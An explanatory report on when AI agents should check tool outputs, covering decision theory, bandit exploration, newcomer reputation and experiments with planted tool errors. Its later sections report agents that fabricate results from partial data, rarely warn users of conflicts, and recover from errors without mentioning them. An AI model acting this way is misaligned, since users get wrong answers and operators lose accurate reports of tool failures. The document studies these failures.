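The bank statement shows which exchange rate was right, but somebody has to look it up. Checking every rate would waste money, but without any checks the agent would never find out that the new service is broken. Deciding how often to check requires estimating the cost of a check and the cost of a mistake.

### What a check is worth

Say that acting on a wrong rate costs the company $50, and that a check costs $2 and catches 90 percent of errors. Checking pays when

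chance of error × share of errors caught × loss > cost of the check.

The new service, still at Beta(9,1), has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, so a check saves 0.10 × 0.90 × $50 = $4.50 on average, more than the $2 it costs. The established service has a 1.1 percent chance of being wrong, so a check saves only about $0.50 and the agent should accept its rate without checking it.

By the same formula, newness matters only when a wrong rate would cost between $22 and $204. In that range, the agent should check the new service but not the old one. Below $22 it should check neither, and above $204 it should check both. If a wrong rate would cost $50, the agent can stop checking the new service after 13 clean results in a row, because they bring its expected error rate low enough. At $200, it needs 81 clean results.

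Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, derive a similar rule for agents that pass work to one another. Their rule has an extra factor for mistakes the agent makes after the check. If the agent would get one payment in five wrong even with the right rate, perhaps by paying the wrong supplier, checking the rate is worth a fifth less.

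They also model a cheap check that can fail along with the tool. In the invoice case, this could be a website that buys its rates from the same exchange as the new service. If a fault at the exchange cut the share of errors the check catches from 90 percent to 20, the check would save only $1 and no longer be worth its $2 cost. In the main version of their model, an agent that becomes more confident that there is such a fault should at some point switch to a more expensive independent check, or stop checking if that costs too much. A company would probably stop using the tool, but the model doesn't give the agent that option.

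Checks also raise false alarms. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a program that inspects an agent's shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system) before they run. On 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8 percent of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the valid ones. If a check on exchange rates were equally accurate, 1,000 rates from the new service would produce 96 real alarms and 90 false ones. The same number from the old service would produce about 10 real alarms and 99 false ones, and a bookkeeper would soon start ignoring the alarms. Althoubi's tests of syntax and of whether the named program existed caught half of all errors with no false alarms. It would make sense to run tests like those on every tool and save the checks that raise more false alarms for tools with poor track records.

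### Information that changes nothing

If one service returns 1.1650 and the other 1.1702, both are below the $1.18 at which the company pays early, so finding out which is right wouldn't change the decision. Decision theorists define the *value of information* as the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. That value is zero if the agent would do the same thing whatever it learned.

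Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, credit this principle to Ronald Howard's 1966 work and point out that it is easy to misapply. A programmer might score each check by how much it is expected to reduce the risk of the planned payment. If the payment has a 10 percent chance of losing $50, that risk is $5. A perfect check would raise the risk to $50 one time in ten and lower it to zero the other nine times, so the average would still be $5, and an agent that scored checks this way would never run one. The saving comes from holding or correcting the payment when the check finds a problem.

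Holding a payment has a cost too. If it costs $25 in late fees, and the check gives the right verdict 90 percent of the time whether the rate is right or wrong, the best choice depends on the loss like this:

| Best choice | New service | Established service |
|---|---|---|
| Pay without checking | Loss under $72 | Loss under $481 |
| Check, then pay or hold | $72 to $1,850 | $481 to $18,600 |
| Hold without checking | Over $1,850 | Over $18,600 |

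Checking now starts at higher losses than $22 and $204 because one good rate in ten sets off a false alarm, and every alarm costs $25. The last row reflects the 1.2 percent chance that a rate from the new service is wrong even after passing the check. With enough at stake, that remaining risk costs nearly as much as holding the payment, so the check isn't worth buying. Wang and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for imperfect checks in general, though the middle range disappears if the check is too expensive. In this example, a perfect check on the new service would remain worth buying however high the stakes rose, as long as it cost less than $22.50.

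The loss in the table is what remains after the company has repaired what it can. If a supplier will return a $1,440 overpayment and the bank charges $30 for the transfer, the loss is $30 and the agent can use either service unchecked. If the money can't be recovered, the loss is $1,440 and the agent should check both. Information that arrives after an irreversible payment is also no use. If tomorrow's bank statement will show the right rate, waiting a day may be the easiest way to check.

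An agent therefore can't decide whether to check a source from its score alone. Wang and colleagues study facts that an agent has stored in memory, which raise the same problem as tool returns. In their example, an agent saved a shipping address sixty days ago. The agent can reasonably use the address for printed documents, but should confirm it before shipping something valuable.

AMV-Guard is a program that applies this reasoning before an agent acts. In a test that varied only the size of the loss, it checked 0 percent of low-loss cases, 16 percent of medium-loss cases and 63 percent of high-loss cases. In ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for testing tool use, it spent 34 percent less on checks than a simpler policy with the same information, and neither approved a harmful action. An agent that checked everything spent more and still carried out harmful actions in 24 percent of cases.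 But AMV-Guard was very cautious, and the agent took an approved action in only 44 percent of cases. In a second environment, AppWorld, a reduced version of AMV-Guard approved harmful actions in 8 percent of cases.

The work on AMV-Guard also shows that an agent can hold back safe actions if it judges checks one at a time. A large payment might need two separate confirmations before it is safe to send. Neither would change the decision alone, so an agent that looks only one check ahead runs neither and holds the payment. In one configuration, letting AMV-Guard look two checks ahead raised the share of safe actions it carried out from 17 percent to 100 percent.

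*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) gives a simpler rule for choosing among several possible answers when each check reduces the final payoff by a fixed percentage, for example through delay. The agent should commit once the probability that its best answer is right exceeds the fraction of the payoff left after another check. When the two services disagree about paying early, the old one is right with probability 0.91. If a check reduces the payoff by 5 percent, 95 percent remains and the agent should check. If it reduces the payoff by 15 percent, 85 percent remains and the agent should go with the old service. Ding and colleagues also found that models made such choices better when given explicit probability estimates.

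### The case for trying new tools

The calculation so far covers only the current payment. A check also adds to a tool's record, which improves later decisions, so the first few checks on a new tool are worth more than their calculated value.

Statisticians study this kind of choice as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown odds and learns about each only by playing it. Playing the best machine so far is *exploitation*, and trying others in case they are better is *exploration*. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) recommends treating an agent's choice of tools as a bandit problem.

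*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent with three options. The first has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 tries, the second 400 times in 1,000, and the third two times in five. A greedy agent, which always picks the option with the highest average, will almost certainly stay with the first forever. Yet the third might well be better, and the agent can find out only by trying it.

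*Thompson sampling* is one solution. The agent draws a plausible success rate at random from its belief about each option, then picks the option with the highest draw. In this example it picks the first option 82 percent of the time, the third 18 percent and the second almost never. Each percentage is the probability, given current evidence, that the option is the best.

Thompson sampling would at first pick the new exchange-rate service on 9 percent of queries. After thirty correct results the share would rise to 34 percent, but if five of the thirty were wrong it would fall to almost nothing. The prior matters a lot, because an agent starting from Beta(1,1) would try the new service only about 1 percent of the time. According to *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (2026), many practical systems still give new items a weak or generic prior.

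*Upper-confidence-bound* rules favor options with little evidence more strongly. They rank each option by its average plus a bonus that shrinks as evidence accumulates. In the version that Russo and colleagues call UCB1, the bonus is √(1.5 × ln *t*/(*a* + *b*)), where *t* is the number of rounds so far and *a* and *b* are the Beta counts. After 1,000 queries, the new service would score 0.90 + 1.02 = 1.92, and the old one 0.99 + 0.10 = 1.09. If the new service was then right 90 percent of the time, the agent would use it for about 280 queries in a row before switching back. It would get about 28 wrong rates in those queries, compared with about three from the old service.

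That much optimism about uncertain options can be worse than none. Russo and colleagues simulated a website that recommends 100 of 1,000 items at a time and counted the expected clicks it lost by not knowing the best list. UCB1 lost 1,223, a greedy rule with no bonus for uncertainty lost 135, and Thompson sampling lost 72. Shrinking UCB1's bonus to a twentieth of its size cut its loss to 115.

Exploration is worth less when the existing tool is already good, because there is less room for improvement. Even if the company could learn the new service's exact reliability for free, and switch if it was better, it would avoid only about one error in 1,900 queries. At $50 an error, that is less than three cents a query. If the old service were known to be right only 90 percent of the time, the same knowledge would prevent one error in 29 queries and be worth $1.74 a query. Exploration is also worth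 less when the tool will be used only a few more times. Russo and colleagues note that a gambler who expects to play fewer rounds than there are machines shouldn't try them all. A company with an excellent service has little reason to look for a better one, but it might still want a second service as a backup, or to detect when the first has frozen.

Bandit methods also assume that the agent finds out whether its choice succeeded, but it can't when errors are silent. *RATED* (Chen and Liao, 2026) applies a bandit method to choosing tools, but its selector learns from errors and timeouts, so it can learn which tools are down but not which ones return wrong rates.

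### Calling a tool without acting on it

Exploration and caution seem to conflict because "using a tool" covers three decisions: whether to call the tool, how much to believe its answer, and what to do with that answer. Learning about a new tool is a good reason to call it, and the risk of a large loss is a good reason to be cautious when acting on its answer. Neither is a reason to believe the answer more or less than the tool's record justifies.

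The company can therefore query both services for every invoice, pay according to the old one, and compare both with the bank statement later. Engineers often call this running a system in *shadow mode*. The company learns about both services from every invoice, whereas in a standard bandit problem the agent learns only about the option it picked. The new service's mistakes don't affect payments, so the trial adds only the query fee and the work of checking.

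Checking only the invoices where the two services disagree about whether to pay early is cheaper still. They should disagree on about 11 in 100, so the lookups would cost $22 instead of $200. This finds every error except the ones both services make, which would affect about one invoice in 900 if their errors are independent. A few random checks on invoices where they agree would guard against the possibility that one service copies the other.

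Shadow mode suits tools that only return information. An agent can't send a trial payment through a new bank connection and then ignore the result. It can instead start using tools like this on tasks where mistakes would do little harm. Russo and colleagues describe a general version of this approach, in which the agent considers only actions whose expected reward is above a set minimum. An action that starts below the minimum can qualify later if trials of similar actions go well. The agent could use the new exchange-rate service first for the approximate prices on the company's website, then for small invoices, and then for larger ones.

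A tool's record on small tasks is a good guide to its performance on large ones if its errors don't depend on the stakes. That is a fair assumption for a buggy program, but not for a tool run by someone dishonest, who can provide good results on small tasks to win trust and then cheat on a large one.

### Newcomers who may not be new

In an open marketplace, a provider with a bad record can close its account and register again under another name. If new names are free, having one is evidence against a provider. Suppose 100 honest providers join a marketplace in a year, and five cheats each register under a new name every month. The cheats are less than 5 percent of the providers but hold 60 of the 160 new names. A buyer who assumed that the provider behind a new name was as likely to be honest as the average provider would be far too trusting.

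*The social cost of cheap pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes this problem for online communities. It shows that a large degree of cooperation can survive even when new identities are free, if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from participants with good reputations.

Dues work when they cost a cheat more than it gains by cheating. Suppose a provider can make $1,000 by cheating before customers notice, and that established providers earn $100 a week while newcomers earn $20. A cheat that starts again under a new name then loses $80 a week until it is fully trusted. If that takes 13 weeks, it loses $1,040, so cheating no longer pays. With a shorter wait, it could profit by cheating and changing its name indefinitely.

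Honest newcomers pay the same $1,040, and Friedman and Resnick proved that this cost is hard to avoid. They modeled a game in which many players meet at random, have finite lives, can change identities and occasionally make mistakes. In that game, no equilibrium (a set of strategies that no player gains by abandoning) sustains significantly more cooperation than paying dues does.

Newcomers can also start with so little trust that they never get the chance to earn more. Hosseini and Nematbakhsh (2009), in *A New Approach to Cold Start in Peer-to-Peer File Sharing Networks*, describe networks that give newcomers the lowest possible trust. Nobody downloads from a newcomer while trusted sources are available, so the newcomer can't earn trust and remains indistinguishable from a cheat. They propose choosing a source at random some of the time, a form of exploration, and giving every volunteer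 one point for offering a file. In their simulation of 46,000 users, 10 percent of choices were random and about 30 users answered each request. A low-trust user who lied about having a file would be caught only once in 300 offers, so the penalty had to exceed 299 points. Honest newcomers pulled ahead of bad providers only after 770 rounds.

Dues don't stop a patient cheat, who can build a good record on small transactions and then cheat on a large one. A hundred correct answers to trivial questions would raise a service from Beta(9,1) to Beta(109,1), an expected reliability of 99.1 percent. The next answer could be a false account number for a $50,000 invoice. The Beta calculation fails here because it assumes that errors don't depend on how much the provider would gain from them. *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Lygizou and Kalles, 2025) discusses a related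 danger in 5G networks, where malicious nodes can learn to drop data undetected. One defense is to keep separate records for small and large transactions. Another is never to risk more on a provider than it would lose by being caught.

Other remedies make identities harder to get or use somebody else's reputation. *Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of seminar slides, covers charging for identifiers, so that newcomers pay an entry fee instead of being treated poorly for weeks. Ford and Strauss argue that disposable identities cause the trouble, not anonymous ones. They propose in-person gatherings where each person gets exactly one pseudonym.

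*Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2026) describes a system in which known parties vouch for newcomers. A newcomer's initial reputation depends on the reputations of its endorsers. If the newcomer behaves badly, its endorsers lose some of their own reputation, and the parties who endorsed them lose a smaller amount. The system also keeps the records of members who leave, so that it can link returning members to their old records. This works only if the system recognizes them, but a cheat using a new name would still need to find new endorsers.

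How much the newcomer problem applies to a tool depends on how the agent got it. It applies fully when an agent picks a currency service from an open directory where anyone can list one. It hardly applies when the company signs a contract with a known vendor or writes the tool itself. The vendor can't easily change its name to escape a bad record, and the company's own program has no record to escape. Such a tool may still be wrong, but the agent just doesn't know yet how reliable it is, and the record of similar tools is a fair starting point. An installed tool can also pass on data from strangers, as a search engine does, and the problem then applies to them.

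### Records that go out of date

An established service can change without notice. If the old service's reliability fell from 99 percent to 80 percent, it might make four errors in its next 20 answers. An agent that weighted every result in its long record equally would lower its reliability estimate only from 98.9 percent to 98.5 percent. An agent that kept only the last 50 results would estimate about 92 percent, but its estimates would also vary more when the service had not changed.

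Russo and colleagues describe a gradual method that also covers periods without checks. In each period, the agent moves both Beta counts a small fraction of the way back toward the prior, then adds any new result. If the fraction is 1 percent a day and nobody checks the old service for a year, the agent's belief goes from Beta(999,11) to about Beta(34,1.3), and the service's expected error rate rises from 1.1 percent to 3.5 percent. After about 411 days, an error is likely enough that a $2 check against a $50 loss is worth paying for again. Without some discounting of old results, the agent would stop checking an established tool and never have a reason to resume.

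Some bandit methods force a system to retry options it hasn't used recently. *Ballad* (2026), a system that chooses among language models for a search task, includes a version that counts only recent rounds. Any model not used in those rounds gets an infinite score, so the system has to try it again. This is reasonable when a bad trial wastes only a little computing time, but a payment system should retry tools in shadow mode.

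Lygizou and Kalles point out that discarding old data at a constant rate can fail because behavior changes at different speeds and times. An agent can instead watch for signs that a tool has changed. In Anand and Singh's simulations, a warning signal, such as a mismatch between two results, appeared on 2 percent of steps when a tool was healthy. When a fault raised that rate to 30 percent, the agent needed about five steps to become 90 percent sure of the fault. When a fault raised it to 99 percent, the agent needed about one step. A second service running in shadow mode could supply such a signal.

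An update makes a tool partly new, and the operator can often see it coming. If one update in ten leaves the old service no more reliable than an untried one, its chance of error just after an update is 0.9 × 1.1 percent + 0.1 × 10 percent, or about 2 percent. When an error would lose $150, the update raises the expected loss from $1.65 to about $3, so a $2 check becomes worthwhile. A few queries with known answers may be enough to show that the update broke nothing obvious, and the agent can then give the old record most of its earlier weight.

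Replacing the agent's model can have a similar effect even if the service stays the same, because the new model might request the wrong currency pair. The company's record covers the service and the model together, so some checks are due after either changes.

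## Experiments in which tools return wrong answers

An agent that weighs its tools well accepts most of what a good tool returns, but checks again when a result contradicts something it has good reason to believe. To test whether real agents do this, researchers change the relevant part of a tool's correct output and give it to the agent with no sign that anything is wrong. They know both the right answer and the planted one, so they can count how often the planted one ends up in the agent's final answer.

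Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of experiment on 14 models in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. The tools were web search, a sub-agent (a second language model that takes on part of the task) and a program that runs Python code.

### Three tools with planted errors

In the search experiment, the agents answered 418 questions from FreshQA, a collection that labels each question by how quickly its answer changes. They wrote their own queries and got up to five results at a time. Another model rewrote those results so that every passage relevant to the question gave the same wrong answer. In one version, an agent looking up the chancellor of Germany might read that it was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. In a second, the results gave the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11". In a third, they named a person who doesn't exist, "Teslan Fengrave".

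In the sub-agent experiment, the task was to summarize three documents. The sub-agent returned five sentences on each, and the agent couldn't see the documents. One altered summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, described the design as using convolution instead of attention. A milder version kept all the true claims and added a false one.

The Python tool ran 300 one-step calculations correctly, but the experimenters then multiplied or divided every number in the output by a hidden factor and reversed the sign half the time. The factor was at most 2 in the plausible version and between 2 and 101 in the other version.

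The *adoption rate* is the share of runs in which the agent's final answer contained the planted error, out of the runs in which the error reached the agent. The *override rate* is the same share on questions the model could answer without the tool, which here means getting at least two of three tries right. These are the averages over the 14 models:

| Tool and planted error | Adoption rate | Override rate |
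|---|---|---|
| Search, plausible answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Search, invented answer | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Search, answer to a different question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent, false claim in place of a true one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent, false claim added to true ones | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code, wrong by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code, wrong by a factor of more than 2 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

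The search and code figures were measured reliably. An AI judge scored the search answers and agreed with the human majority on 197 of 200, and a simple program scored the arithmetic. Summaries are harder to grade. Three people each chose a different label for 29 of the 155 summaries, though the judge agreed with the human majority on 94 percent of the rest.

A model that resists one tool's errors may accept another's. Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted 4.9 percent of the plausible errors from code and 67.7 percent of those from search. GPT-5.4-nano adopted 60.4 percent of those from code and 83.4 percent of those from search. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same family, but not with every tool. *When Tools Fail*, which introduces a test called ToolMaze, reports that as models get larger, their tolerance of tool faults improves 3.66 times more slowly than their basic task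 performance.

Most of the 14 models are small or cheap, so Yang and colleagues also tried 90 of the search questions on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models adopted 49 to 59 percent of the plausible errors, and their override rates were 33 to 40 percent. Each model answered each question only once, so the estimates are rough. The 95 percent interval for Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 14 to 55 percent. GPT-5.4 was also behind the GPT-5.6 models that the experimenters used to write the false material. Still, these results don't suggest that the problem is limited to weak models.

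### The same wrong number from a tool and from a user

Yang and colleagues also presented the same wrong arithmetic results to six of the models as numbers supplied by the user. The models adopted them in 1.8 percent of runs, compared with 40.2 percent when the Python tool returned them. When the numbers appeared under the heading "Context", the rate was 3.8 percent.

The wording of the prompts, rather than greater trust in tools than in people, may explain why models adopted errors far more often from the Python tool than from the user. The instructions for that tool included the sentence "Use the tool to solve the problem", which a model could take to mean that its job was to report the tool's result. The instructions for search and the sub-agent only mentioned that a tool was available, and there the source of an error made little difference. Models adopted 75.4 percent of plausible search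 errors from the tool and 77.4 percent from the user. For summaries, the rates were 39.0 and 36.7 percent.

A model can also work out a sum for itself, which it can't do with a fact such as who is chancellor. When the user supplied *correct* numbers, accuracy was about three points lower than with the tool, as one would expect if the models were mostly ignoring the user's number and doing the calculation themselves. Yang and colleagues point out that the setups differed in tool access and conversation structure as well as presentation. So the gap between 40.2 and 1.8 percent shows that tests on pasted text can be a very poor guide to how a model will treat a tool, but not how much of the gap is due to trust.

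In *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) also tested how framing changes the effect of a misleading clue. They collected clues from cases where using a tool had turned a confident right answer into a wrong one, then put each clue back into a prompt under different descriptions, with no tool in use. Averaged over three models, the clue overturned the right answer 50 percent of the time as a tool result, 44 percent as context and 69 percent in a prompt framed as reflection. These rates are high partly because every clue came from a case where a model had already been misled. But a claim can evidently persuade a model without being labeled a tool result.

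### Doubts that never reach the user

Some models write that a tool's result looks wrong and then use it anyway. Two of the Qwen models that Yang and colleagues tested make their full reasoning available. In the runs where they adopted a plausible wrong number from the Python tool, the smaller model mentioned a conflict in its final reasoning 88 percent of the time and the larger one 96 percent. Their final reasoning contained the correct value in 73 and 64 percent of these same runs, respectively.

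The count of conflicts is slightly too high because it includes remarks about rounding and formatting. When people checked a sample of search runs, they also disagreed with about one in six of the conflicts the AI judge had found. The correct values are harder to dismiss. For the GPT and Gemini models, only summaries of the reasoning were available, and often not even those. GPT-5.4-mini's summaries mentioned a conflict in 4 percent of such runs. In the rest, the model may not have noticed a conflict, or the summary may have left it out.

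Whether or not they noticed the planted errors, nearly all the models rarely warned users about them. Across search and code, 1,085 of the 25,659 answers containing a planted error (4.2 percent) warned the user that something might be wrong. Muse-Glimmer-30B wrote 727 of those warnings, in about half of its search answers that contained an error, which shows that a model can use a doubtful result and still flag it. Without Muse-Glimmer-30B, the rate was 1.5 percent.

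Agents notice explicit errors much more reliably than plausible wrong values. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested six models in 1,920 trials. The agents treated a failure as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8 percent when it returned a plausible wrong value. But they also reported problems in 26.8 percent of trials where nothing was wrong, so the second figure is only 32 points above the false-alarm rate. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) likewise concludes that agents report a failure honestly when they are told about it, and make up values mainly when they would have to infer the failure themselves.

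### When accepting a wrong answer is reasonable

High adoption rates don't prove that agents rely too much on tools. People give agents tools because the tools are right more often than the model's memory, and an agent that rejected every tool result would have the best possible adoption rate, zero, but would be useless.

Suppose a model's memory is right on 70 percent of questions, search is right on 95 percent, and their errors are independent. Search is right and memory wrong on 0.95 × 0.30 = 28.5 percent of questions, and memory is right and search wrong on 0.05 × 0.70 = 3.5 percent. Both are wrong on another 1.5 percent, where we assume their answers differ. The two therefore conflict on 33.5 percent of questions, and search is right in 28.5/33.5, or about 85 percent, of those conflicts. With no other information, the model should use the search answer in every conflict, so its adoption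 rate would be 100 percent in an experiment that plants only wrong answers.

The tools in the experiment appear even more reliable than this. The six models that Yang and colleagues studied most closely got 53 percent of the search questions right from memory and 94 percent right with unaltered search results. By the same calculation, search would be right in about 88 percent of conflicts. On arithmetic, the models scored 86 percent alone and 99.8 percent with an unaltered Python tool, so the tool would be right in nearly 99 percent of conflicts.

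The override rate partly addresses this objection because it includes only questions the model could get right by itself. But a model doesn't know which of its answers are right, though it may know how sure it is of each one. As with the two exchange-rate services, when the model and the tool disagree, the model should use the source more likely to be right on that question. It should therefore keep its own answer if its confidence is higher than the tool's reliability.

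Suppose the model's 70 percent is an average over two equal groups of questions, and its memory is right 99 percent of the time on one and 41 percent on the other. When search contradicts it on a question from the well-known group, the model is right 83 percent of the time and should keep its answer. On the other group, search is right 92 percent of the time, so the model should accept the search result, even though it will sometimes abandon a correct guess. The override rate combines both groups. A model that gets a question right only half the time still has a 50 percent chance of passing the test of two right answers in three.

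The study's highest override rate came from an extra test in which agents answered multiple-choice questions about long texts by asking a sub-agent for a reading report. False reports overrode 91.9 percent of the answers that the agents had got right without a report. But the agents had almost no grounds for rejecting a report, since they chose correctly among the four options only 40 percent of the time without one and 99 percent of the time with an honest one.

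The override rate for plausible search errors was 54 percent on questions whose answers never change and 56 percent on questions whose answers change fast. A model that considered whether its memory might be out of date should have a far lower rate on the first kind. Without a tool, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered search results.

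A model can check a tool's arithmetic without any outside source. On sums they could do alone, the models adopted 51 percent of plausible errors that kept the right sign and 16 percent of those that reversed it. They were evidently paying some attention to the results, but they still accepted some reversed signs, which are easy to spot.

Some wrong answers were transplanted from other questions, such as "11" for the chancellor of Germany. That answer can't be right however reliable the search engine is, so the 12.6 percent adoption rate for transplanted answers is good evidence of overreliance. The 6.6 percent override rate is stronger evidence, though not quite conclusive, because a transplanted answer can happen to be of a suitable kind, such as one year in place of another. Invented names are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model can't rule out that someone named Teslan Fengrave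 recently took office.

The drop from 68.0 percent for plausible answers to 12.6 percent for transplanted ones also counts in the models' favor, because it means they don't accept every answer. The 56.4 percent override rate for plausible answers must include both reasonable deference and mistakes, but nobody can tell how much of each without a measure of how sure the models were.

Zhao and colleagues measured this on four sets of reasoning problems, using Python and Wikipedia as tools. They also proved a version of the rule about confidence. Let *p* be the probability the model gives the correct answer before it uses a tool, and let η be the *log-odds* of that answer, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Let *M* be the log-odds that the tool's evidence alone would support. Suppose the final belief is a weighted blend of η and *M*. The model then minimizes its expected error by giving the tool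 no weight if η is at least the average of *M*, and some weight if η is lower.

For Qwen3-Coder-30B, using a tool turned a right answer into a wrong one in 15.2 percent of the cases where the model's own belief was stronger, and in 0.5 percent of the others. Part of that difference is automatic, because only an answer that starts out right can become wrong. To account for this, Zhao and colleagues shuffled the changes in belief at random among the cases. In the stronger-belief cases, answers then went from right to wrong 6 percent of the time, or 10 percent when the shuffling was limited to problems of similar difficulty. Harmful changes were therefore more common in the real data than in the shuffled data, but the excess was smaller than the gap between 15.2 and 0.5 percent suggests. An agent can't apply the rule directly, because η depends on knowing which answer is correct.

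The tools in that study were not set up to return wrong answers, and in some cases the model made a mistake even though the tool's output was correct. On one question, a Python calculation showed that two ways of writing an answer were equal. The model had been 99 percent sure of the option that included both, but then switched to the option with only the number.

Planted errors may also be more persuasive than natural ones. In Yang and colleagues' search test, every relevant result gave the same wrong answer, none contained the correct one, and all kept their original web domains. Real search results rarely all contain the same error. *ToolGate* (2026) examined natural errors by image-analysis tools that helped an agent answer questions about pictures. When the agent had the right answer before the call and the tool's output was wrong, the agent ended up wrong in 43 of 309 cases (13.9 percent).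 An AI model judged which outputs were wrong, and the tasks are too different for a close comparison, but this rate is much lower than the 56.4 percent figure.

An agent that defers to a tool should still tell the user when the tool's answer conflicts with its own. If search is right in 85 percent of conflicts, an agent that always sides with it gives the user a wrong answer in the other 15 percent. Even a model that rightly keeps its answer on a well-known fact should go from 99 percent sure to 83 percent when a good search engine contradicts it. The user would want to know about the conflict in either case, so the 4.2 percent warning rate is harder to defend than the adoption rates.

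### Errors that persist and errors that pass

The agents with corrupted tools often made extra calls, especially to Python, but these couldn't help them. A repeated search returned the same altered results, a new search returned different results with the same wrong answer, and the Python tool applied the same hidden factor every time.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, tested whether wrong answers from a tool leave an agent worse off than no evidence at all. Their agents could take up to eight steps. The tools returned correct information, wrong information throughout, or no evidence, in which case the agent had to rely on what it already knew. The prompt and the available actions were the same in all three conditions. HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from more than one Wikipedia page, is scored by F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely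 the words of an answer match the correct one. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Task and model | Correct returns | No evidence | Wrong returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Fact checking (FEVER), Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Math problems with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

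Wrong evidence was worse than none in every case. These scores also show how often a tool can fail before it stops being useful. Suppose search returned correct results for some HotpotQA questions and only wrong results for the rest. Qwen2.5-7B's average score would fall to 22.3, its score with no evidence, when 56 percent of the questions got wrong results. GPT-4o would fall to its own no-evidence score at 21 percent. Because the stronger model already knows more, it gains less from a good tool and can lose more from a bad one. An operator should therefore require an untried tool to be more reliable before connecting it to a capable model than to a weak one.

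All the models in this study date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current models, and GPT-4o answered only 100 questions. Believing falsehoods also doesn't fully explain the collapse. The wrong returns were paragraphs about something other than what the agent had asked for, and GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight steps, which looks more like struggling to find an answer than confidently giving a wrong one. When Qwen2.5-7B instead got pages on related topics that didn't contain the answer, it scored 9.5, still well below the 22.3 it scored with no evidence.

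*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, seems at first to contradict this. It also uses HotpotQA, but starts from runs in which the agent had succeeded. The experimenters replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, let the agent continue, and left all later outputs unaltered. They did this 3,175 times, with three models and six kinds of alteration. In 87.5 percent of the runs they judged, the agent still reached the right answer. GPT-4.1 did so 94 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the alteration, and Llama-3.3-70B 71 to 78 percent.

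The two results are consistent because the agents in the second experiment could get good evidence later. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar case by misdirecting only the first search. Qwen2.5-7B then scored 39.1, which is 87 percent of its score when every search returned correct results and far above its score with no evidence. The agents in the ICML experiment also had the advantage of facing only questions they had already solved once, whereas Zhang and colleagues included questions that their agents would have failed anyway.

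A single error can still do harm. In another test by Zhang and colleagues, replacing only the first search result with off-target text caused a large share of the performance drop that Qwen2.5-7B showed when every result was wrong. One bad result had little effect on GPT-4o. Both the model and the kind of error affect whether an agent can recover.

Some of the most likely faults in new tools, such as a reversed currency pair, are persistent. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) tests data-analysis agents with both temporary and repeated errors. For example, the tool might return a believable sales figure from a different store, while the original table still has the right one. In some runs the check is corrupted as well, so the test distinguishes agents that never checked from those that checked and got bad evidence.

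Agents that recover from a tool's wrong answer often don't mention the error. In 54.8 percent of the judged runs in *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, the agent reached the right answer without acknowledging that earlier evidence had been wrong. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or plainly irrelevant, but usually not when it was fluent and wrong. The user still gets a correct answer, but the operator doesn't learn from the agent that the tool failed, so the tool's record may look better than it should.

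Errors can also add up when a task needs several tools. Yang and colleagues had six models look up a literary fact, convert it to a number with a table, and do a calculation with the Python tool. When the tools returned correct results, the models got more than 98 percent of these tasks right. When both tools returned plausible errors, the models got 26 percent right if the fact came from a sub-agent and 20 percent if it came from search.

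### Data with a piece missing

A tool's output can mislead an agent even if it contains no false statements. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a small web server, and set one tool to fail in each of 2,100 runs. The agents finished correctly in 45.6 percent of the runs, reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result in 37.1 percent, and stated a wrong or unsupported result in 17.3 percent.

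The outcome depended heavily on what the failure looked like. When the operating system refused access to a file, 78.1 percent of runs ended with an honest failure and 15.3 percent with a false result. When a tool returned only part of the data and gave no sign that the rest was missing, 38.3 percent ended with a false result. In one case an agent added up half of the rows and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true total was $48,750.

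The 38.3 percent figure probably understates the effect of partial data, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, it changed nothing, for instance when the correct return had only one row. Kaynar and colleagues also ran a cleaner comparison where the same tool failed at the same point and only the content of the return varied. The agents stated false results in 35.2 percent of runs with partial data, 19.8 percent with an empty return and 16.0 percent with a message that the data was unavailable.

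Kaynar and colleagues call the cause *silent ingestion*, meaning that the agent accepts faulty data when it first receives it and builds on it. In 554 of 609 runs with partial or garbled data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once. Repeating the call would have returned the same faulty data. Every task had another route to the answer, but an agent that sees nothing wrong has no reason to look for one.

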